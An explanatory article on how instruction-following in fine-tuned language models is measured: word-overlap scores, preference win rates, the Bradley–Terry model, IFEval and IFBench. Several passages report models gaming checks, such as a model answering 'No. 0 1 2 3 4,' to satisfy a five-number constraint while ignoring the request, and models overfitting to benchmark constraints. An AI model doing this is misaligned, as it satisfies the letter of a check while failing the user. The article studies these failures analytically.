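# Evaluating instruction-following in fine-tuned language models, and preference-based methods such as DPO

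## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to follow an instruction?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The model follows an instruction when it responds to a user's prompt by doing what the prompt asks, which makes it useful as an assistant. Developers get this behaviour through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller and more specialised body of data. Checking whether fine-tuning worked is difficult because most prompts have no single correct response to compare with. One widely used fine-tuning method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains a model on judgements about which of two responses is better, and researchers usually evaluate the result by collecting more judgements of the same kind, so training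 and evaluation share much of their vocabulary and some weaknesses.

### The order of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. This teaches it grammar, facts and many general skills, but not the habit of answering. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with "George W. Bush", but then went on to write about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the calendar for 2009. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the same problem with summaries, where a pretrained model given an article and an instruction to summarise it will probably write more of the article.

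In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce good responses to instructions. This teaches it the format of an answer and the basics of following instructions. SFT takes surprisingly little data. Xiao and Zhu say typical SFT sets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, while pretraining uses billions or trillions of tokens. They also cite a case in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples made a 65-billion-parameter model competitive with models that had received far more fine-tuning. One explanation is that the model already has the ability after pretraining and SFT mostly brings it out.

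Preference training comes next and shifts the model towards the kind of response people choose when they compare two. Lambert describes it as mostly teaching style and preferences that are hard to write down, with a smaller gain in capability. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict people's choices, then train the language model to earn high rewards. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model. Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each response and rewards those that pass. This improves performance on tasks that a program can check.

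Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, after each stage of training. Between SFT and DPO, its score rose from 12.4 to 33.5 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with those of a fixed opponent. It rose from 72.8 to 81.1 on IFEval, a test of checkable constraints, and only from 65.9 to 68.7 on MMLU, a test of knowledge. The final model, after RLVR, scored 34.5, 82.4 and 68.2 on the same three tests. This is one model family, but the pattern fits Lambert's description.

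### Requests and constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues separate an instruction into a task and a constraint, using an example much like "Write a recipe for tiramisu. Do not use any word twice." The task is the request, which here is to write a recipe. The constraint is a condition that the response must meet whatever the task, which here is to avoid repeating words. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) score the two parts separately. Response quality measures how well the response answers the request, and constraint satisfaction measures whether it meets the conditions.

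A response can easily meet the constraint or give a useful recipe without doing both. An ordinary recipe ("Whip the mascarpone, then dip the biscuits in coffee") breaks the constraint at its second "the", while "Tiramisu: delicious!" meets it but doesn't explain how to make the dish. The following response barely does both, since it leaves out the quantities a cook would want: "Whisk yolks with sugar; fold in mascarpone. Dip ladyfingers into espresso, layer, chill overnight, dust cocoa."

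Strong models produce failures like "Tiramisu: delicious!" in practice. Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an explanation, and three LLM judges (language models asked to rate responses) gave its response an average score of 9.33 out of 10. When they added the constraint that the response contain exactly five numbers, the model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which meets the constraint, and the judges gave it 2.00. The model could plainly do the task, but a test of the constraint alone would have counted the second response as a full success.

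Some of this drop in quality comes from the constraint itself rather than from a failure of the model. A model can easily write an explanation under a requirement to include five numbers, but a ban on repeated words makes it hard to write a recipe. The judges rate each response only as an answer to the request, so they will mark down stilted prose even when the user's constraint made it stilted. In some prompts, a model can satisfy only the request or only the constraint, and Pyatkin and colleagues checked their prompts by hand to remove such cases.

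When satisfying a constraint conflicts with answering the request well, models balance the two differently. Pyatkin and colleagues compared constraint scores with quality ratings for four existing models. The two measures agreed most closely for Tülu 3 70B and conflicted most for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which suggests that the Qwen model tends to satisfy the constraint at the expense of the request.

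The distinction between request and constraint is convenient but sometimes unclear. One prompt in Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark reads "Count from 10 to 50 but only print multiples of 7", and removing the condition changes the task. Earlier research mostly did not make this distinction. In their survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, Lou, Zhang and Yin (2024) count as instructions everything from a one-line template to the page of guidance that a human annotator might receive, including a list of things to avoid. However, they report that models given such guidance as one long block of text tended to overlook its negations, warnings and limits on the form of the output, which are mostly what researchers now call constraints.

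### Four kinds of measurement

We can't observe instruction-following directly, so we use a score to represent it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with this problem in mind in *Measuring what Matters*. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon, and ask how well the score supports claims about that phenomenon, a property psychologists call construct validity. One of their recommendations is to measure the parts of a composite phenomenon separately, which is a reason to score the request and the constraint separately.

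They also counted metrics. Exact matching against a known answer appeared in 81.3% of the benchmarks, LLM judges in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. (The benchmarks date from 2018 to 2024, so judges are probably more common by now.) Exact matching suits sums and multiple-choice questions. It is hopeless for recipes, and open-ended responses generally call for one of these:

| Measurement | What it needs | What it can miss |
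|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a reference answer (ROUGE, BLEU) | A model answer for each prompt, written in advance | Good responses in different words; a broken constraint in otherwise similar text |
| Verifier: a short program that checks a constraint | A constraint that code can test | Whether the response answers the request at all |
| Rubric: a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt | Someone to write the criteria, and a person or LLM judge to apply them | Anything the writer left out; the judge's mistakes |
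| Pairwise preference | A second response, and a person or LLM judge to choose | Whether either response is any good; which quality decided the choice |

The tiramisu responses would score quite differently under these methods. An ordinary recipe overlaps well with a cookbook's version, but it fails the verifier and loses perhaps one point on a rubric that lists the constraint among its criteria. In a pairwise comparison with the repetition-free version, either response could win, depending on whether the judge gives more weight to the quality of the recipe or to following the constraint.

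### The probability of a response

Training methods and some evaluations use a different quantity, the probability the model assigns to a given response. The model assigns probabilities one token at a time, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens so far. Suppose a response has three tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5, the second 0.2 given the first, and the third 0.9 given the first two. The probability of the whole response is the product, 0.09.

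In practice everyone uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the log-probability under a model $\pi$ is

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

In the example, the sum is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11, or about −2.41, which is the natural logarithm of 0.09. The main reason for using logarithms is that the probability of a long response can be too small for a computer to represent. A response of 500 tokens at 0.5 each has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, while its logarithm is about −347. The sum is also the basis of the SFT objective. As Xiao and Zhu describe it, training raises the sum for the example responses, counting only the tokens of the response and not those of the prompt.

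A response's log-probability is a sum of terms that are each zero or negative, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. "Tiramisu: delicious!" may well have a higher total than a full recipe just because it is shorter. Yoon and colleagues use the average per token instead. A probable response also isn't necessarily a good one. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded a small model directly for producing likely text, it drifted into long, repetitive responses, and its quality ratings fell by about half.

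Log-probabilities can also measure how far training has moved a model. Preference training starts from a fixed model, called the reference model (no relation to a reference answer). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses generated by the trained model, of each response's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each 50%, and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training had changed nothing, it would be zero. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. RLHF commonly subtracts a multiple of the log-probability difference from the training objective to keep the model from moving too far from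 the reference model. The divergence does not measure quality, since a model can get better or worse as it moves away from the reference model.

### Preference pairs and win rates

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. Typically a model generates both responses and a person picks the better one, but an LLM judge or a verifier can also do this. Pyatkin and colleagues used a verifier to build pairs in which the chosen response met every constraint and the rejected response broke at least one.

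In evaluation, the two responses come from different models. The win rate is how often people or a judge prefer a model's responses to those of a fixed opponent on the same prompts. Ties usually count as half a win. In one comparison, Yoon and colleagues tested two versions of Tülu 3 8B against each other on 300 prompts. One version won 229, tied 42 and lost 29, so its win rate was (229 + 21)/300, or 83.3%. A model compared with an exact copy of itself should get 50%.

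Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that only win rates meet two requirements for scoring a model, allowing for variants that stretch or compress the preference probabilities before averaging. First, with a single prompt and one response each from the model and its opponent, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's response. Second, the score must weight prompts and both sides' responses by how often they occur. The proof concerns what preference data alone can support, and does not show that the preferences track instruction-following. It also leaves the evaluator to choose the prompts, the opponent and the judge, and an 83% win rate is hard to interpret without knowing all three.

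### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from individual comparisons to a score for each response, most methods rely on a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response $A$ a single number $r(A)$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)),$$

where $\text{sigmoid}(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. RLHF reward models usually learn $r$ by making the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula, and the DPO loss relies on the same formula.

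This assumption is stronger than it looks. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C about 78% of the time. The model multiplies the odds of 1.5 to 1 and 2.33 to 1 to get 3.5 to 1, which is a probability of 3.5/4.5, or 0.778. If people in fact chose A over C 72% of the time, no set of scores could reproduce all three figures, even though everyone would agree that the order is A, B, C.

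Real preferences need not obey this, or even produce a ranking. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces cycles in human preferences to different attributes deciding different comparisons. Suppose three tiramisu recipes differ in how well they keep the constraint, how complete they are and how clearly they read. From best to worst, they rank A, B, C on the constraint; B, C, A on completeness; and C, A, B on clarity. A judge who picks whichever recipe is better on two of the three points will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three annotators who each judge on a different point will produce the same cycle by majority vote. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) notes that cycles arise naturally wherever several skills or strategies are involved.

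Language models show the effect too, which matters because they do much of the judging. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a condition weaker than Bradley–Terry: if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In every combination of model and dataset, the models' choices violated this condition by more than sampling noise could explain, and controlling for the order and labelling of the options did not remove the effect. Statistical significance doesn't measure the size of the violations, so a single score per response may still be a decent approximation for many purposes.

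Zhang and Ranganath show that when the Bradley–Terry model holds, a single model achieves the highest possible win rate against every opponent. If Bradley–Terry doesn't hold, the best model against one opponent may not be the best against another.

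## What do word-overlap scores say about instruction-following?

Word-overlap scores measure how many words and phrases a response shares with a reference answer. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed *BLEU* for machine translation in the early 2000s because human evaluations could take months. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced similar scores for summaries, and researchers later used both on instruction-tuned models. The scores are poor evidence of whether a particular response does what the prompt asks, but they work better than their reputation suggests when the references are good.

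### BLEU and ROUGE

Both scores count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU is based on precision, the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It counts each n-gram at most as often as the reference contains it, so "Friday Friday Friday" gets credit for one "Friday" and not three. Call this precision $p_n$, and let $c$ and $r$ be the lengths of the response and the reference. The usual version combines the precisions for n-grams of one to four words:

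$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

BP is the brevity penalty, which BLEU includes because precision alone favours short responses. If the reference is "The meeting was moved to Friday" and the response is "The meeting was moved", every n-gram in the response occurs in the reference. All four precisions are therefore 1, and the penalty alone lowers the score to 0.61. With several references, an n-gram can match any of them.

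ROUGE-N is based on recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the response contains:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence instead, which is the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that list has $L$ words, the response $m$ words and the reference $k$ words, then

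$$P = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{k}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2L}{m + k}.$$

Here is how three responses score against "The meeting was moved to Friday":

| Response | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting was not moved to Friday | No | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| The meeting was moved | Yes, but leaves out the day | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
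| It now takes place on Friday | Yes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The false response scores higher than the correct paraphrase in every column. It contains all six reference words in order, so its ROUGE-L score is 12/13, while the paraphrase shares only "Friday" and scores 2/12. The formulas treat all words alike, so "The meeting was also moved to Friday" would get the same scores as the version with "not". Two of the responses have no four-word run in common with the reference, which would make their BLEU scores zero, so the BLEU scores in the table are calculated with 1 added to the numerator and denominator of every precision. BLEU normally pools its counts over a whole test set, where zeros are rare.

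### Embedding scores and perplexity

*BERTScore* (2019) gives credit for similar meaning as well as identical words. A pretrained model, BERT, turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The method matches each response token to the reference token with the most similar embedding, then averages those similarities to get a precision. Matching in the other direction gives a recall, and the two combine into an F1 score as in ROUGE-L. "Takes place on Friday" can now get partial credit. But adding "not" leaves the other six words with close counterparts, so the false sentence will probably still score high. Scores also depend on the embedding model. *BERTScore* recommends a large RoBERTa model for English, but found no configuration that clearly beat all the others.

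Evaluators can measure perplexity without having the model generate a response. They take reference answers that the model did not see in training and compute the probability it assigns to each token. The held-out token loss is the average negative log-probability per token, and perplexity is the exponential of that loss. The three-token response with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a loss of 2.41/3, or 0.80, and a perplexity of 2.2, the same as a uniform choice among 2.2 tokens at each step.

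SFT minimises this same quantity on its training examples, so measuring it is a natural way to check that SFT is working. But a model that would have written "It now takes place on Friday" may give the reference wording a low probability. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the loss does not distinguish between an important error, such as inventing a fact, and a harmless choice among synonyms.

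### The first instruction benchmarks

In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 language-processing tasks, each with a written definition and examples, from 88 contributors. They trained a model, Tk-Instruct, on some of the tasks and tested it on others, including 119 in English. They chose ROUGE-L as a single score for all the test tasks, which ranged from deciding whether one sentence implies another to tagging keywords.

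This choice made sense for short, closed answers. If the reference is "yes" and the model responds with one word, ROUGE-L is 1 for "yes" and 0 for anything else, so it equals accuracy. Across several models and types of classification task, the correlation between ROUGE-L and accuracy was 0.970. Wang and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare responses with the reference answers on 60 tasks. Across several models, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.998 with the share of responses they rated at least as good as the reference.

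The correlation of 0.998 is based on averages for whole models, so it is little evidence about single responses. The models' scores were also far apart. On the English tasks, an untuned T5 model scored 30.2, InstructGPT 52.1 and Tk-Instruct 62.0, and almost any sensible measure can rank models that differ so much. It is less clear that ROUGE-L can measure small differences reliably. *Toward Zero-Shot Instruction Following* (2023) used the same benchmark, with exact matching for classification and ROUGE-L for generation, and cited a gain of 1.34 ROUGE-L points as evidence that highlighting the crucial sentences of an instruction helps.

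Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) also used ROUGE-L on these 119 tasks in *Self-Instruct*. They started with 175 tasks written by people, had GPT-3 generate about 52,000 more instructions with example responses, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result. GPT-3's score rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to InstructGPT's 40.8.

Part of this rise probably came from learning when to stop. Untuned GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not end its responses. Extra text greatly lowers ROUGE-L, and a correct one-word answer followed by 99 other words scores only 0.02 out of 1. GPT-3 had scored 45.0 on the same tasks in the earlier Super-NaturalInstructions experiments, where the prompt included two worked examples. Other details of the two set-ups may have differed, but the score of 6.8 clearly understates the model's ability.

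*Self-Instruct* also tested models on 252 new instructions closer to what users might want, such as drafting emails. Automatic metrics could not handle many of these tasks, so the people who wrote the instructions rated the responses on a four-level scale. GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions had a higher ROUGE-L score on the benchmark than the Self-Instruct model, 49.5 against 39.9, but the Self-Instruct model did much better on the new instructions. This reversal can't be attributed to ROUGE-L alone, because the tasks changed along with the measure. The paper attributes the higher benchmark score to training data that resembled the test in style and format. It also reports that adding generated instructions stopped helping on the benchmark after a few hundred, while human ratings on the new instructions kept improving until about 16,000.

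### What happened with summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tested overlap scores on a more open task, summarising Reddit posts in under 48 tokens. They hired people to choose the better of two summaries and used the choices for RLHF. They also checked how often various automatic scores, including the reward model's, agreed with a person's choice. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so high agreement could not result from simply favouring the better model. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement.

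| Agreement with a labeler's choice | Pairs from a 1.3B supervised model | Pairs from a 6.7B supervised model | Pairs from a 6.7B model trained on human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Log-probability under a 6.7B supervised model | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Another labeler | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |

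ROUGE predicted labelers' preferences about as well as choosing the longer summary did, and no better than chance on pairs of summaries from the best model. Those pairs were harder to judge, since agreement among labelers also fell to about 60%. But the reward model still matched labelers' choices 62% of the time, so the summaries differed in ways that people noticed and ROUGE did not capture.

Stiennon and colleagues then generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post with the 1.3B supervised model and used each score to select the best one. As the number of summaries grew, people's ratings of those selected by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than their ratings of those selected by a reward model. But when the researchers trained a model hard enough against an early reward model, people began to like the summaries less.

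The fully trained models show the same disagreement. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3B model trained on human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times larger. Yet the human-feedback models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised ones. This is less surprising given that supervised training teaches a model to reproduce reference summaries and ROUGE measures resemblance to them. Some of the human-feedback models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the gap for the 6.7B models. *Direct Preference Optimization* later used the same kind of Reddit summaries and reported win rates instead of ROUGE.

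The references were part of the problem. If people prefer a model's summary to the reference, making it more like the reference may well make it worse. The researchers found a clearer case in a widely used set of news articles, where labelers rated the reference summaries 5.54 out of 7 on average and the first three sentences of each article 6.23. Length explained most, but not all, of this difference. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labelers strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information not in the article. The references were "highlights" from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

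### BLEU with better references

By 2025, strong language models could write the references. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare responses from two models, and had other models write reference answers. They then checked how often users had preferred the response with the higher BLEU score, leaving out ties. With five references per prompt, BLEU matched the user's preference 74.2% of the time. Two strong reward models did so 76.7% and 77.6% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the second), and choosing the longer response did so 65.1% of the time.

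This is a much better result than ROUGE had on Reddit summaries, but the task was also easier. Chatbot Arena pairs usually come from two different models, which may differ a lot in quality, and length alone predicted preferences better than it had for summaries. Length is a fairer baseline, and BLEU beat it by 9 points, while the reward models beat it by about 12.

Counting words may work this well partly because good responses tend to share more facts and formatting choices with a good reference, and longer responses contain many of both. For example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The response with the higher BLEU score had the same language headings and the same figure of 6.1 billion as the reference, while the other gave wrong figures. Near-copies with the wrong meaning, such as "The meeting was not moved to Friday", are probably rare among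 real responses.

Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the reference. It was over 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but 60.9% with one from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, which was worse than going by length. Stronger models did not always write more useful references, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references were on average 4.5 times as long as the responses, and agreement was only 69.5%. Across the reference models, agreement tended to be lower when the mismatch in length was larger (a correlation of −0.78). BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent answers can look different.

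Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as a training reward. For each prompt, the model generated eight responses, and training made the ones with above-average BLEU scores more likely. They chose 5,000 prompts on which the starting model had scored worst, and used the reference answers that came with the dataset, a little under half of them written by people. For comparison they ran the same training with a reward model, and also trained models by SFT on the same references. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, all graded by an LLM judge:

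| Starting model | Before training | SFT, one pass through the data | SFT, same number of steps as BLEU | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (after initial SFT) | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

The models clearly learned something from BLEU. When the researchers gave the two Qwen models random rewards as a control, the larger one barely changed, at 35.3, and the smaller one got worse, at 25.8. BLEU came within 1.3 points of the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B, fell 2.4 points behind on Qwen2.5-3B and was slightly ahead on Llama. It was also faster, taking between 1 and 5 milliseconds to score a response, depending on the software, compared with 39 for the smaller reward model.

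BLEU training compares less favourably with SFT, which did better on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama when run for the same number of steps. A fair comparison is difficult, since SFT needed nine passes through the data to reach that number, while BLEU training generates eight responses per prompt. Still, both methods need the same references, and a developer who has them could simply train on them. BLEU training may be preferable for factual accuracy. On two of three question sets, an automatic fact-checker scored the BLEU-trained 7B model higher than either alternative, with 89.0 on one set against 87.0 for the model trained with the reward model and 81.6 for SFT. On the third, BLEU and the reward model were practically tied.

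A check by human readers was inconclusive. Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not seen any of the models' outputs before, compared 120 pairs of responses from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. One rated the BLEU-trained version's response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Those figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so the second reader preferred the reward-model-trained version's response in 47.5% of pairs, and may have preferred it more often than the BLEU-trained version's.

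A reference model's agreement with users also did not reliably predict how well its references worked for training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on references from each of five models, using 1,000 prompts. The correlation between a reference model's agreement with users and the trained model's score was 0.34, which is very weak evidence with only five cases. Gemini's references raised the average score to 34.6, barely above the starting point, possibly because they averaged about 670 tokens and the model could write at most 512 during training.

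### When a word-level score is still informative

Overlap scores are most reliable when only one wording is right, as when the answer is a label, a name or an exact quotation. Even then, the evaluator should check what a response that takes no effort would score. Wang and colleagues warn that copying the input can produce a high ROUGE-L score on rewriting and error-correction tasks. If a model is told to correct "She go to school every day" and returns the sentence unchanged, it scores 0.83 against "She goes to school every day".

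For more open requests, several good references of about the right length help. In the first example, adding "The meeting now takes place on Friday" as a second reference and taking the better match raises the correct paraphrase's score from 0.17 to 0.77, while the false response stays at 0.92. More references make the scores fairer to good responses but don't catch a small change that reverses the meaning. If the prompt sets a word limit or requires a keyword, a verifier can check that directly.

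Overlap scores are also useful as a quick check for regressions, meaning things an update has broken. A developer can run the same prompts before and after each change and score both sets of responses against the same references. A sudden drop may mean the model now fails to end its responses, as untuned GPT-3 did, or answers in the wrong format. A drop of a point or two could just reflect different phrasing, and the developer would have to read the responses to find out.

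## How do checkable constraints test instruction-following, and do the scores carry over?

Benchmarks with verifiable constraints cost little to run, and the verifier always gives the same result for the same response. The best known is IFEval, which Google researchers published in 2023. Its scores carry over only partly to other instructions. Models that did well on IFEval did much worse on unfamiliar constraints, and in later experiments, results also depended on the wording of a constraint and the number of constraints in a prompt.

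### How IFEval works

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, chose 25 types of constraint that a program can check. They sorted them into nine groups:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word a given number of times |
| Language | 1 | Respond entirely in one language |
| Length | 4 | Stay under a word limit |
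| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Detectable format | 6 | Give exactly three bullet points |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request before answering |
| Letter case | 3 | Use no capital letters |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

To build the prompts, the researchers first attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a request such as "write an essay". Some combinations made no sense, so they used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts. They then had a model rephrase the remaining prompts, because a benchmark with a single phrasing for each constraint might only measure how well models handle that phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand, which left 541 prompts.

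Each constraint type has its own verifier. The one for "no commas" searches the response for a comma, and the one for a word limit counts the words. Neither checks whether the response answers the request.

Some of the constraints are also very easy to meet. One prompt gives the model up to 487 words to say who built the first artificial ice rink. The sample response gives a name, a place and a year in about a dozen words. A model would probably pass even if it ignored the limit.

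### Four ways to calculate the score

A simple verifier sometimes fails a response that a person would accept. Suppose a prompt says to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts the last five words in bold. Markdown puts asterisks around bold text, so an exact search for the phrase finds nothing. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two scores. Under strict scoring, the verifier checks only the response as the model wrote it. Under loose scoring, it also checks edited copies, and the response passes if any version does.

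There are three possible edits: removing common font markers such as asterisks, removing the first line (which might be "Sure, here it is:") and removing the last line (which might be "Hope it helps."). The verifier tries every combination of them, including no edits at all, which makes $2^3 = 8$ versions. If $T_1, \dots, T_8$ are the eight combinations, then

$$\text{loose}(y, c) = \max_{t = 1, \dots, 8} \text{strict}(T_t(y), c),$$

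where $\text{strict}(y, c)$ is 1 if response $y$ meets constraint $c$ and 0 if it doesn't.

Loose scoring can make the opposite mistake and pass a response that breaks the constraint. If the limit is 50 words and the model writes 55, deleting an eight-word first line leaves 47, so the response passes even though the user received all 55. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

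There are also two ways to count passes. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which the response meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met (the paper calls each constraint a "verifiable instruction"). Here is an example with three prompts:

| Prompt | Constraints met | All met? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| B | 1 of 2 | No |
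| C | 3 of 3 | Yes |

Two of the three prompts pass, so prompt-level accuracy is 67%. Five of the six constraints pass, so instruction-level accuracy is 83%. Prompt-level accuracy is usually lower, but not always. A model that meets the only constraint in one prompt and none of the three in another has 50% prompt-level accuracy and 25% instruction-level accuracy.

With strict or loose scoring and two ways of counting, every model gets four accuracies. These were the first published results:

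| Model | Prompt-level, strict | Instruction-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 55.8% | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Loose scoring added only 2 to 4 points, so stray formatting and polite introductions explain few of the failures. The choice of accuracy metric mattered more. PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, scored 43% or 59% for the same responses, depending on the metric. IFEval scores from different reports are therefore hard to compare unless both reports name the metric they used.

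### Why IFEval stopped separating models

GPT-4's 77% was a high score in 2023. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *EUREKA* that most of the leading models they tested scored above 75%, and that models were improving faster at instruction-following than at the other language abilities they studied. By 2025, according to Pyatkin and colleagues, many models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. When a very small model scores nearly as high as a very large one, the benchmark no longer helps much in choosing between them.

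Some of this progress was surely real, but developers could also train models specifically for the test. The 25 constraint types and their verifiers are public, so anyone can attach the same constraints to new requests and train on the result. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the Nemotron-4 340B technical report, which describes synthetic training data made this way. A model trained on such data may learn to count bullet points and avoid commas without getting better at following constraints in general.

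### IFBench and its new constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues made IFBench to test whether models could follow constraints they had not been trained on. It has 58 new constraint types in seven categories: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, copy and custom. One constraint, for example, requires two statements for every question in the response. The researchers collected some of the constraints by asking language model users what they had tried, and wrote others to cover basic skills such as copying part of the prompt. They took the requests from unreleased prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The benchmark has 300 prompts, each with one or two constraints.

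IFBench has two settings. In the single-turn setting, the user's message contains both the request and the constraints. In the multi-turn setting, the user follows an earlier request and response by asking for a rewrite that meets a constraint. As with IFEval, scoring can be strict or loose.

When IFBench launched in 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. After DPO, the Tülu 3 8B model discussed earlier scored 81.1 on IFEval but 25.5 on IFBench. It met 94% of IFEval's constraints on detectable formats and content, but scored 7% in IFBench's "words" category.

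Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The drop in scores on IFBench doesn't prove this by itself, because they deliberately chose difficult constraints for that test. Keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions is harder than leaving out commas, so even a model that had never seen either test would probably do worse on IFBench. One of their training experiments gives more direct evidence. They trained a model on IFEval's constraint types but with different numbers from the test. For example, the maximum number of sentences ranged from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. This model did consistently worse than one trained on the same range as the test, so what it learned was partly tied to the numbers in its training data.

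### IFBench scores in 2026

Models improved quickly on IFBench as well. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by an independent testing company, ranked Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. These are loose, prompt-level accuracies. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company averages five attempts at each of the 294 questions in the single-turn dataset.

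Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its Intelligence Index on 16 June, saying that the benchmark was saturated and no longer distinguished leading models well enough. The current version of the index, 5.0.1, combines nine other evaluations into one score. The company still runs IFBench on new models and publishes the results separately.

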